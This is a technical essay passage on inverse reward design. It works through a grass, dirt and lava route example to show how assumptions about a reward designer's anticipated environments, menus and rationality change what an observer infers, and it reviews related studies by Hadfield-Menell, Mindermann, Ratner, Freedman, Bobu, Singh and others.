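Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that two reward functions should count as equally likely if they produce similar behaviour in the training environment. For true rewards, as opposed to proxies, this is only approximately right. For example, a true reward that subtracts 0.75 per grass cell instead of 2 also favours the dirt route, but only by −6 to −6.25. At β = 1, an engineer who held it would write G with probability 0.36, compared with 0.495 for an engineer who wants G, because choosing S by mistake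 would reduce her true reward only slightly. The two probabilities become equal only as β goes to infinity. G and GL are exactly tied at every β because they give each route in the training world the same value.

Mindermann and colleagues conclude that inverse reward design learns too little from a finished proxy. They argue that even a human reader would struggle to tell from Alice's flight-shopping reward whether she minds overnight legs. They simulated a designer who chose repeatedly from the full menu of proxy rewards in one training environment, and compared this with choices from small, randomly drawn menus. After as few as five choices, the small menus led to better behaviour in new environments. Asking the designer to choose again from the full menu doesn't help, because her choices keep identifying the same best behaviour.

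### If she may have thought of lava

Now suppose the engineer had both worlds in mind and wanted one proxy for both. She scores each proxy by the total true reward across the two worlds.

| She wants | Total if she writes S | Total if she writes G | Total if she writes GL | Chance she writes G (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −7 | −9 | −11 | 0.117 |
| G | −13 | −9 | −11 | 0.867 |
| GL | −23 | −19 | −11 | 0.0003 |

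G and GL are no longer equivalent, because in the second world G sends the robot across the lava and GL sends it around. An engineer who wants lava avoided now loses 8 units by writing G. After an engineer writes G, the posterior is 0.12 for S, 0.88 for G and 0.0003 for GL, and the robot takes the lava route. The proxy and β are the same as before, so leaving lava out of the proxy is now strong evidence against GL only because the engineer considered a world with lava in it.

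Often the observer doesn't know whether she did. He can then give each possible set of anticipated situations a probability and average the likelihoods:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \sum_{\tilde M} P(\tilde M)\, P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M)$$

If there is a 50% chance that the designer considered the lava world as well as the training world, the posterior is 0.11 for S, 0.65 for G and 0.24 for GL. The probability of GL is still above the threshold of 0.2, so the robot takes the detour. It switches to the lava route once the chance that she considered lava passes about 58%.

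Under this mixture, the explicit penalty is also evidence that the designer wants lava avoided. With the same 50% chance, writing GL raises the probability that she does to 0.67, whereas writing G lowers it to 0.24.

The formula assumes that what the designer thinks of is independent of what she wants, which is doubtful for dangers. Suppose an engineer who wants lava avoided has a 90% chance of thinking of it, and one who doesn't has a 50% chance. The posterior probability of GL after she writes G falls from 0.24 to 0.06, and the robot crosses the lava. If people reliably think of the things they fear, their omissions are stronger evidence than the simple mixture implies. Anyone modeling forgetting therefore has to specify whether designers forget harmless and disastrous things equally often.

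### Do designers work this way?

Designers usually start from particular environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe an engineer who picks some representative traffic scenarios, finds a reward that works in them, and revises it after meeting a scenario where it fails. Programs that write reward functions automatically are built to start from a particular environment. *RDA* defines the task as finding the reward whose trained policy scores best in one given environment.

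But programs of this kind select among rewards that something else has proposed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such programs, describes how a language model drafts candidates from a task description and often from the environment's source code. Testing in the environment cannot distinguish behaviourally equivalent drafts, so which one is selected depends on what the language model tends to write. The Boltzmann formula assumes that a human designer picks among equivalent proxies at random, but she has habits too, and testing does not guarantee a random choice.

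Whether designers judge proxies by behaviour is less clear. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning. They found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which suggests that designers watch what the agent does. The researchers also observed 30 experts designing rewards for a small gridworld in which an agent must keep itself fed but can only eat when it isn't thirsty. The experts typically set rewards by asking how good each action was in each state, although the agent maximises the total over a whole run. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended.

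An engineer who rates terrains one at a time gives a different kind of evidence from one who tests routes. If lava is on her list, she will give it a number whether or not the training world contains any, and a zero would mean she doesn't mind it. Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for inverse reward design, because the experts' rewards were not true specifications of the task. That is a good reason to reject the literal designer model, but it doesn't show that designers favour proxies in proportion to the behaviour they produce.

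A designer who checks a robot's behavior by watching it can miss problems that aren't visible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test in which two of its authors watched clips of trained robots and rated whether they completed the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of tabletop manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. In one Assistax task, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which doesn't show on video. A designer watching the clips could hardly tell apart two rewards that differ only in how they treat force, even though she anticipated the situation. The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, and some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the benchmark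 scores, since robots scored high on HumanoidBench's walking task without walking properly.

The premise that she gives other environments no weight is the most fragile of the four. He and Dragan stress that a car's reward has to work in any environment it will meet, so a conscientious designer cares about more than she tests. Even a little of this concern changes the inference. Suppose the engineer gives the lava world a fifth of the weight of the training world. The posterior of GL after she writes G is then 0.19, and the robot crosses the lava. A 20% chance that she considered the lava world in full instead leaves GL at 0.37. Leaving lava out of the reward is more informative when every designer gives the lava world slight weight than when one in five gives it full weight, because the loss from driving over lava is large enough to matter even at a fifth of the weight.

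In a study by He and Dragan, 14 robotics experts tuned rewards for a simulated car merging into a lane. A program then proposed environments expected to reveal the most about the true reward. In several of these environments, the car behaved in ways the experts rated as bad, including near misses, without breaking any of the seven rules the study used to count failures. The experts evidently hadn't provided for those situations, but the result can't show whether they hadn't considered them or had considered similar ones and predicted the car's behaviour wrongly.

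Finally, the robot needs information about which situations the designer considered. A log of simulator runs is an imperfect record, because it leaves out situations she only imagined and may include some she never looked at. He and Dragan mention several million miles of driving data as a possible pool of environments. That is far more than a designer can test, so treating the whole pool as anticipated would attribute to her decisions she never made. In the route example, if the robot wrongly treats lava as something she considered, it crosses, and she loses 8 units if she wanted lava avoided. If it wrongly treats lava as something she didn't consider, it takes an unnecessary detour and she loses 2.

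### One choice for several environments, or several choices

When she anticipates more than one environment, the observer needs a rule for combining them. The calculation with both worlds used the rule that He and Dragan give for a designer who writes a single proxy for all N environments. If ξᵢ(r̃) is the robot's trajectory in environment i under proxy r̃, the rule is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\xi_i(\tilde r))\right)}{\sum_{\tilde r'} \exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\xi_i(\tilde r'))\right)}$$

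Ratner and colleagues consider a designer who writes a separate proxy for each environment. They assume that she makes each choice independently once her true reward is fixed, which gives a product of separately normalised probabilities:

$$P(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_N \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, r(\xi_i(\tilde r_i))\right)}{\sum_{\tilde r'} \exp\left(\beta\, r(\xi_i(\tilde r'))\right)}$$

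If the engineer writes G for both worlds, the numerators of the two rules are identical, but the posteriors differ.

| Assumption (β = 1) | Posterior of S | Posterior of G | Posterior of GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training world anticipated | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One choice, rewards summed over both worlds | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |
| A separate choice for each world | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0006 |
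| One choice, rewards averaged over both worlds | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The difference comes from the alternatives the observer thinks the designer had. A designer making one choice could have written S, G or GL, so the normaliser has three terms. A designer making two choices could have written any of nine pairs, such as GL for the training world and S for the second, so the product of the two normalisers has nine terms. If the designer wants G, only one of the three single proxies gets the best total, but four of the nine pairs do. Writing G twice is therefore a less distinctive sign of wanting G than writing it once for both worlds.

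The odds of G against S follow the same pattern, starting at 4.7 to 1 after the training world alone. The second world leaves them unchanged if she chooses separately for each world, because S and G give the same value to both of its routes. If she makes one choice for both worlds, the odds rise to 7.4 to 1, because an engineer who wants G now has a reason to write G rather than GL.

When the designer chooses a proxy separately for each world, she can also write different proxies without contradicting herself. Under the literal model, no true reward could explain her writing G for the training world and S for the second. With separate choices, that pair gives exactly the same posterior as writing G twice, because S and G lead to the same behaviour in the second world.

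The observer should choose the rule that matches what the designer did, but the papers don't always distinguish the two rules. Ratner and colleagues also interpret single proxies that people wrote for several environments at once. They multiply the probabilities for the separate environments and write the result with a proportionality sign. Normalising this product over the menu cancels the separate normalisers and gives the summed rule. If each factor instead keeps its own normaliser, the observer treats one choice as several. He and Dragan use the summed rule in their main text, but their appendix on adding new features uses a product with a normaliser for each environment.

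Averaging the rewards instead of summing them divides the exponent by N, which is equivalent to replacing β with β/N. With two worlds, this raises the posterior of GL from 0.0003 to 0.02. The effect grows with the number of environments. Suppose the engineer considers ten worlds, nine copies of the training world and one lava world. If she writes G, the posterior of GL is 0.0004 under the summed rule and 0.31 under the averaged rule, so the robot crosses the lava under the summed rule and goes around it under the averaged rule.

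Averaging suits a designer who expects the robot to spend a tenth of its time near lava and who cares about typical performance. Forgetting lava then lowers the average only slightly, so the mistake is plausible. Summing suits a designer who checks each environment properly, but it also counts nine nearly identical lawns as nine tests, which makes an error about grass seem almost impossible. Neither rule is right for every designer, and the observer has to choose between them before applying a value of β estimated with one environment to ten.

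### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot crosses dirt, grass and lava to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that inferred a posterior over reward functions and planned for the worst one in a sample from it, measuring how often each robot touched lava.

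In the two simpler versions, the robot could identify terrain directly, and the experimenters drew the proxy uniformly at random. One version left lava out of training, which tested an omission like the engineer's. The other used two sensors that gave matching readings for every training cell, so putting the weight on either sensor produced the same behaviour in training. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The inferring robots touched lava less often than the literal robot in both versions, and in the second they headed for cells that both sensors read as the target.

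The two harder versions gave the robot no lava detector. Each terrain type produced noisy 50-dimensional readings, and the experimenters set the proxy reward to +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, they used linear regression to predict these values from the raw readings, with 1,000 examples of each of the three known terrains. The results were close to those of the simpler versions. In the other, they trained a classifier on the known terrains and assigned the values to its outputs, and every method did worse. The classifier had to label each lava cell as one of the known terrains, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as the target.

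These experiments show that a robot can avoid unfamiliar terrain by combining the inference with cautious planning. They provide almost no support for the designer model, since a random proxy is what a designer with β = 0 would write. The robot avoided lava because no behaviour in training depended on the weight for lava. Any model that is consistent with behavioural equivalence would have left that weight just as uncertain, whatever it assumed about the designer's skill.

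The robot's detour around the lava also depends largely on its caution. When candidate rewards produce the same behaviour, the observer can only fall back on his prior to choose between them, and the prior in the route example contains a reward that penalises lava but none that favours it. If we add a fourth candidate like GL but with +10 for lava, and give it the same prior probability, the average weight on lava is zero and a robot that maximises expected reward takes the lava route. A robot that plans for the worst case still takes the detour, but it would avoid anything new, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede.

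Worst-case planning depends on details unrelated to the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a preliminary comparison that taking the worst reward function separately at each time step worked much better than taking it once for the whole trajectory, because no single sampled function had to be the worst for every terrain at once. The number of samples also matters. When the designer anticipates both worlds, the posterior probability of GL is only 0.0003, but a robot that draws 1,000 reward functions has a 29% chance of drawing GL at least once, in which case it will go around the lava.

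### Designing separately for each environment

Ratner and colleagues compared two ways of designing rewards in experiments with people. In joint design, a participant writes one reward for all the training environments. In independent design, she writes one for each environment, and the product rule combines them. Participants set the weights with sliders and could watch the resulting behaviour.

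In the first study, 30 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk designed rewards for five gridworlds, none of which contained all the terrain types. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Each participant used both methods. The experimenters then measured regret in new environments, including 100 randomly generated gridworlds. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

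Part of independent design's advantage could have come from treating proxies as evidence rather than from dividing up the work. To check this, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced the regret from joint design in the gridworlds, but independent design still did significantly better there (p < 0.001) and with the robot arm (p < 0.0001).

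Three more gridworld studies, each with 80 participants, examined when the method helps. Across them, independent design took 25.7% less time on average and led to 43.6% less regret.

| What varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| How many rewards produce the desired route | Environments where many rewards work took less time but led to more regret. The regret advantage of independent design was clear there and not significant where few rewards work. |
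| Share of the five terrain types in each environment | Independent design did better with three or four types present, and about the same as joint design with two or five. |
| Number of environments (3, 5, 7 or 9) | Independent design had lower regret and higher ease ratings overall, but saved significant time only with five environments. |

The first result fits the account of behavioural equivalence, in which all rewards that produce the desired route in an environment are equivalent there. When there are many such rewards, a participant finds one quickly, but her choice is less informative about new environments than when there are few and she has to search longer. The second result shows why dividing the work across environments helps. When an environment lacks some terrain types, she has fewer weights to set, and other environments can supply evidence about the missing ones. If every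 environment contains every terrain type, she has to set all the weights each time.

The studies don't test whether designers naturally judge proxies by behaviour, because the task made them do so. The experimenters chose a true reward so that they could calculate regret, showed participants the route or arm movement it produced, and asked for a reward that would reproduce it. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers must work out the desired behaviour themselves. The experimenters also told participants exactly which environments to consider and used the same list in the inference, so the premises about anticipation were true by design. Within those limits, the studies show that people can write useful proxies for one situation at a time, and that an observer who accounts for the situation each was written for can combine them into a reward that works elsewhere.

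### Proxies that do not depend on the deployment environment

Marklund and colleagues make a different assumption about what the designer knows. They require the proxy to be independent of the agent's environment once the true reward is fixed. The designer may know what kinds of environment are likely, but she can't tailor the proxy to the one the agent will actually meet. Marklund and colleagues describe a setting in which she specifies the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment.

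The independence assumption concerns the deployment environment, and the designer model in inverse reward design concerns the anticipated environments, so both can hold. If every engineer considers only the training world, wherever her robot is going, her proxy depends on that world and her true reward but not on the destination. The independence assumption fails when engineers foresee where their robots will go. Suppose half the robots go to the training world and half to the lava world, and each engineer designs only for her robot's destination. An engineer who wants lava avoided writes G with probability 0.495 if her robot is going to the training world and 0.0003 if it is going to the lava world. Anyone who knows what she wants and sees that she wrote G can be more than 99.9% sure that her robot isn't going to the lava world.

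Under the independence assumption, encountering lava doesn't change how the robot should interpret the proxy, provided the designer's wishes are also unrelated to the environment. But if she may have known the site, finding lava all over it gives the robot reason to think she knew about the lava. Raising the probability that she considered lava from 50% to 90% lowers the posterior probability of GL from 0.24 to 0.05, and the robot stops avoiding lava.

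The independence assumption suits a general-purpose agent whose maker can't foresee its circumstances. It fits poorly when an engineer tunes a reward in a faithful simulation of the factory where the robot will work. The automated designers that *RDA* defines also choose a reward for one given environment, so if the robot is deployed there, the proxy depends directly on the deployment environment.

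## What the designer can write and what she believes about the robot

When the engineer had the lava world in mind and still wrote G, the probability that she wants lava avoided fell to 0.0003. That figure assumes she could have written GL instead. If her robot's sensors recognise only grass and dirt, she cannot mention lava and can choose only between S and G.

Suppose the designer wants lava avoided and has both worlds in mind. Under S the robot crosses the grass and the lava, for a total true reward of −23. Under G it crosses only the lava, for −19. G is the best reward she can write, so at β = 1 she writes it with probability 0.98. A designer who wants G also writes it with probability 0.98, and one who wants S writes it with probability 0.12. The posterior after G is 0.06 for S and 0.47 each for G and GL.

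If she had considered only the training world, the posterior would be the same, because S and G send the robot along the same route in the lava world. Her omission of lava is evidence about lava only if she had a reason to include it and was able to. The previous section covered the reason, and the menu determines whether she was able to.

### Options the designer forgets

An engineer may also fail to think of a lava penalty that she is able to write. Suppose that, regardless of what she wants, she overlooks GL 30% of the time and otherwise chooses from the full menu. Her chance of writing G is then a weighted average of her chance under the full menu (weight 70%) and her chance under the menu without GL (weight 30%).

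| Her menu (both worlds in mind, β = 1) | Posterior of S | Posterior of G | Posterior of GL | Route in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, G and GL | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.0003 | Lava route |
| S and G | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Detour |
| GL overlooked 30% of the time | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.22 | Detour |

The robot switches to the detour once the chance of forgetting passes about 26%.

Overlooking the lava penalty has a larger effect than overlooking the lava world. If the engineer always has GL on her menu but forgets the lava world 30% of the time, the posterior probability of GL is 0.15 and the robot crosses the lava. An engineer who forgets the lava world but wants lava avoided still writes GL about half the time, because GL and G look equally good to her. If the penalty doesn't occur to her, she nearly always writes G.

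Economists have studied this kind of forgetting in shoppers. A person's consideration set is the set of options she actually considers, which may be smaller than the set she could choose from. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out that economists usually infer preferences from choices by assuming that people consider everything available, although marketing research has found that consumers ignore many brands. They give the example of someone who picks the best result on the first page of a web search. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers it to a result on a later page.

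Manzini and Mariotti's model in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014) is the closest match to the forgetful engineer. Their agent notices each option with some fixed probability and picks the best one she has noticed. If the engineer always notices S and G, notices GL with probability 0.7, and makes no other mistakes, she is the forgetful designer from the first section with f = 0.3, and the posterior of GL is 0.23.

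The two models predict different effects of removing an option from the menu. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, if an engineer wants lava avoided, removing GL raises her chance of writing G from 0.3 to 1, but removing G leaves her chance of writing GL at 0.7. For a Boltzmann designer, removing any option raises the chances of all the others. If she has only the training world in mind, for instance, removing G raises her chance of writing GL from 0.495 to 0.98.

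Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies determine both the agent's preferences and her chance of noticing each option. But a designer usually writes only one proxy, so the observer has no frequencies and must get the 30% from somewhere else. He also cannot let the consideration set vary freely, because if he can decide afterwards what the engineer overlooked, he can reconcile her choice with almost any true reward. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) warn that the model of Masatlioglu and colleagues is hard to test with few alternatives, because it is consistent with any pattern of choices among three items, which is the number of proxies in the route example.

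### When the observer assumes the wrong menu

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when an observer is wrong about the options a person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

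Freedman and colleagues ran experiments in four gridworlds with lava, using simulated demonstrations rather than proxies. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from her own set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set, and ran 24 cases for each way the two sets could differ.

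| How the robot's assumed set differed from the real one | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contained every real option, plus a better one the person lacked | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Missed some real options and contained a better one the person lacked | 2.06 | 24.7 |
| Partly overlapped, with the best option in both sets | about 0 | 1.2 |

The median loss was zero in every condition, so most errors about the options did not change the robot's behaviour. The largest losses occurred when the person chose the worst option in the set the robot assumed she had, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

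The route example can produce a similar reversal. Suppose the engineer wants lava avoided and chooses G from a menu of S and G, but the observer thinks she chose from G and GL. He takes her choice as evidence that she doesn't mind lava, because he thinks she rejected GL, which avoids it. He also misses the evidence about grass, because he doesn't know she rejected S, which crosses it. His posterior is 0.50 for S, 0.50 for G and 0.0002 for GL. If he had known the real menu, he would have given S only 0.06.

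Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes such reversals less likely. When the best option was in both the designer's real set and the assumed one, assuming extra options even helped slightly on average. But the advice can fail if the designer lacked the option that mattered. If an engineer couldn't write GL but the observer assumes she could, the posterior of GL falls from 0.47 to 0.0003, and she loses 8 units when the robot crosses the lava.

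The experiments drew most of the sets at random, which Freedman and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They also tried one plausible human bias in a fifth gridworld. People often take "goal" to mean "end", so the simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed she had considered others too. She had to give a demonstration that crossed lava, and the robot misread it, which reduced the reward by 0.67 units.

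If the designer writes a proxy reward outside the set the observer assumed she would choose from, he at least knows that his assumption was wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on some safe behaviour.

### Many proxies for the same behaviour

Even when the menu has the right kinds of option, the number of each kind matters. In the training world, one proxy on the original menu leads to the grass route and two lead to the dirt route. Suppose the menu instead had ten proxies that lead to the dirt route, perhaps because the engineer can choose among many penalties for grass. If she writes G, the posterior probability of S rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

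The rise comes from the normaliser. An engineer who wants S now has ten ways to make the same mistake, and the Boltzmann formula assigns probability to each separately. It predicts that she will write one of the ten 58% of the time, up from 21% when there were two. As the number of duplicates grows, the posterior of S approaches its prior of 1/3.

Duplicates can arise without anyone adding them deliberately. For example, the observer might assume that the engineer penalises each step by 1 and picks a grass penalty in multiples of 0.5. Penalties of 0 and 0.5 lead to the grass route, and all larger ones lead to the dirt route. For the same engineer and proxy, the posterior of S after G is 0.08 if he thinks the penalty can go up to 2, and 0.22 if he thinks it can go up to 10.

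*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice rule, which is the basis of the Boltzmann model and was meant for distinct options. If a person is equally happy to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the model gives each side a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right, almost identical to the first, the probability of going left drops to 0.25.

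Their remedy is to divide each option's exponential by a measure of how many similar options there are. Bobu and colleagues wrote it for trajectories. Carried over to proxies that produce identical behaviour, it becomes

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi)\mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\right)}{n(\tilde r)}$$

where n(r̃) is the number of proxies on the menu that lead to the same behaviour as r̃. In the training world this gives S a posterior of 0.06 after G, whether the menu has two proxies for the dirt route or ten.

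Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In a control version with one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left path. Another 37 participants saw one good path on the left and three on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, and the corrected model predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. With so few participants, this is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but weaker evidence that the corrected model is exactly right.

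The correction has drawbacks. When behaviours are similar but not identical, the observer has to replace the count with a measure of similarity. He must choose which features to compare and a bandwidth, which sets how close two behaviours must be before they are treated as alike. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, the corrected model inferred rewards better when the simulated people followed it, and worse when they were Boltzmann-rational.

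They also had 12 people demonstrate tasks to a robot arm and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative trajectories. With a single demonstration, the corrected model gave steadier answers than the Boltzmann model on two of the three tasks. With all 12 people's demonstrations pooled, it gave less steady answers than the Boltzmann model when the samples were small. An observer who estimates a normaliser from sampled proxies faces the same kind of instability, and the single-demonstration result is more relevant when the designer writes only one reward.

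Whether to correct for duplicates also depends on how she searches. If she decides on a route and then looks for weights that produce it, she is choosing among behaviours, and the number of weights that produce each one shouldn't affect her choice. If she picks weights more or less at random, she is more likely to get a behaviour that many weights produce, and the uncorrected count is right.

### Letting the observer choose the menu

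An observer who gives the designer a short menu of reward functions knows which options she had. Mindermann and colleagues build their method, active inverse reward design, on this idea. The designer answers a series of questions, each about which of a few reward functions would make the agent behave best in the training environment.

An observer can also learn things from a short menu that he cannot learn from a free choice. Alice's finished proxy shows only that the 7-dollar nonstop flight is best for her. To learn how she feels about overnight legs, the observer needs her to compare flights she would never buy if the nonstop were available. He therefore offers her two reward functions, neither of which penalises stops. One selects a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, so the observer learns that she would rather pay 2 dollars more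 than fly overnight.

A designer who never errs and chooses from a full menu of ten proxies can give only ten different answers. If the observer instead asks her to compare pairs, he can eventually learn her complete ranking of the ten, which is one of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

To pick a good menu, Mindermann and colleagues calculate how much information about the true reward her answer should provide:

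$$I = H[\tilde r \mid \text{menu}] - \mathbb{E}_{r}\,H[\tilde r \mid \text{menu}, r]$$

H is entropy, so the first term is the observer's uncertainty about which proxy she will pick. The second is the uncertainty he would still have if he knew her true reward, and it comes only from her inconsistency. A question is useful if he can't predict her answer now but could if he knew what she wanted.

Searching every possible menu takes too long, so the method builds the menu one proxy at a time, adding whichever proxy raises the expected information most. In another version, the designer sets the weights of one to three features and the method fixes the rest, so she can choose from hundreds of reward functions by moving sliders.

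Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and 20 features, and in a gridworld with 20 hot or cold objects that the agent should approach or avoid. A simulated designer answered 20 questions in one training environment, and the researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments. Well-chosen menus of five proxies led to much less regret than random menus of five or repeated choices from the full menu. Building menus one proxy at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random menus. Larger menus did better on the first question, before the observer had roughly identified the best behaviour.

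The observer could learn complex rewards even when the menus offered only simple ones. In one test, the true reward depended on products of features, but the designer chose only among weighted sums of features. The observer still recovered the true reward well if his candidate rewards included such products. If he assumed the true reward was a weighted sum, he became confident and the agent did badly.

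These results describe an ideal respondent, because the simulated designer followed the same Boltzmann formula that the inference used, with the same β of 0.5. Mindermann and colleagues expect real people to choose more accurately from short menus than from long ones, but did not test this. A human designer may also struggle to compare two bad behaviours that differ in many ways.

The method would not have solved the engineer's lava problem. Alice could reveal her dislike of overnight flights because some were on sale in the training environment. The engineer's training world has no lava, so no menu of proxies can make the robot cross any there, and her answers can't reveal whether she minds. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest choosing the environments as well as the menus.

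### Designing for an imperfect robot

So far, the designer has mostly expected the robot to plan perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a slightly erratic robot that picks its route by the exponential rule. If the designer expects that kind of robot, she has a reason to exaggerate the rewards she writes.

Suppose she wants G. If she writes G, the dirt route is worth 4 more than the grass route, the robot strays onto the grass about 2% of the time, and her expected true reward is −6.07. If she halves all the weights, the difference shrinks to 2, the robot strays 12% of the time, and her expected true reward falls to −6.48. Doubling the weights would raise it to −6.00. With a perfect planner, all three versions would earn −6.

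Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which route is best, but the designer can also exaggerate a single weight. Suppose an engineer's true penalty for grass is 1 per cell. She expects −6.27 if she writes that penalty, because the robot often strays, and −6.02 if she writes G, which has a penalty of 2. A robot that takes the 2 literally will later refuse a shortcut that saves three steps and crosses two grass cells, although she would have gained 1 unit from it.

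Uncertainty about the robot gives the designer another reason to exaggerate. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study a leader who adds rewards to an environment to steer a follower. A slight error in the leader's model of the follower can make her result much worse, because a small change in the follower's rewards can change his best choice. He may also break a tie the wrong way or fail to choose the best option. Their solution protects her against all of these, and it exists if she can get her best result without using her whole budget of added rewards. A designer who follows this approach includes some weight in her proxy as a safety margin, to keep the robot's choice clear of ties.

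### Rewards that help a limited agent

Singh and colleagues showed that a good reward can differ from the true one in kind as well as in size. Their main example is the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, which has 36 cells and some internal walls. Food and water are in different corners, which vary between worlds but stay fixed during an agent's 75,000-step lifetime.

- At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.
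- Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. It removes hunger for one step.
- Drinking works only at the water. It removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step.
- The agent's fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

Fitness here plays the part of the true reward, and it gives no credit for drinking. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. They gave each one to an agent that learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. The best function was this one:

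| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step if it is also thirsty. With this small penalty, it learns to fetch water long before it learns that water lets it eat. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalised thirst in this way. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents with too large a penalty stayed near the water and ate too little.

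An observer who read this table as a statement of goals would conclude that the designer cares about thirst, and might also conclude that she prefers a fed agent to be thirsty, since 1.0 is more than 0.5. Singh and colleagues set the bottom row aside when they measure the thirst penalty, because the agent is almost always hungry. The rewards in that row hardly affect behaviour, so they are poor evidence of what the designer wants.

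Adding a constant to a reward can change how a learning agent behaves. Among rewards that ignore thirst, those that gave zero for hunger and a positive value for food did very badly, while the best reward that could take any two values did much better. A perfect planner would behave identically under both, because they differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The learning agents, however, began with value estimates close to zero. Singh and colleagues suggest that a negative reward for hunger therefore probably made untried actions look better than familiar ones, which led the agents to explore.

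Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim that a designer should often give a limited agent goals that differ from her own, and that the best goals depend on the agent's limits. They tested this with simulated birds that foraged for worms. The designer wanted only to maximise the number of worms eaten.

| The agent's limitation | Worms per step with the true reward | With the best other reward | For comparison, a much better-equipped agent or route |
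|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a worm only when standing on it | 0.00001 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| Cannot tell two dark cells apart | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Ignores how the wind depends on the worm's position | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.083 |

In the first case, the best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done recently. This made the bird search systematically instead of returning to places it had already emptied. If the weights were literally the designer's preferences, she would care almost seven times as much about novelty as about worms. In the other two cases, the best rewards penalised places where the bird's predictions kept failing, and the birds learned to walk around them.

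In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. Rewarding novelty helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It made no difference to an agent that acted at random or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. They conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward other than the true one.

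These experiments show that helpful rewards exist. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this "weak mitigation" of the agent's limits. Someone still has to find such a reward, and Singh and colleagues did so by testing thousands of functions by computer. Sorg and colleagues also searched by running simulated agents. A person working by hand may only approximate what such a search finds, and experts who wrote rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world often got them wrong. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis adjust the reward while the agent is running, so the reward at any moment depends partly on what the agent has experienced so far.

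### Mistaking an aid for a goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish their problem from the earlier work of Singh and Sorg, in which a capable designer compensates for a limited agent. In inverse reward design, the designer is limited, and her proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes. But the formula for the Boltzmann designer covers both cases if the observer supplies the right robot model, because it scores a proxy only by the behaviour the designer expects it to produce.

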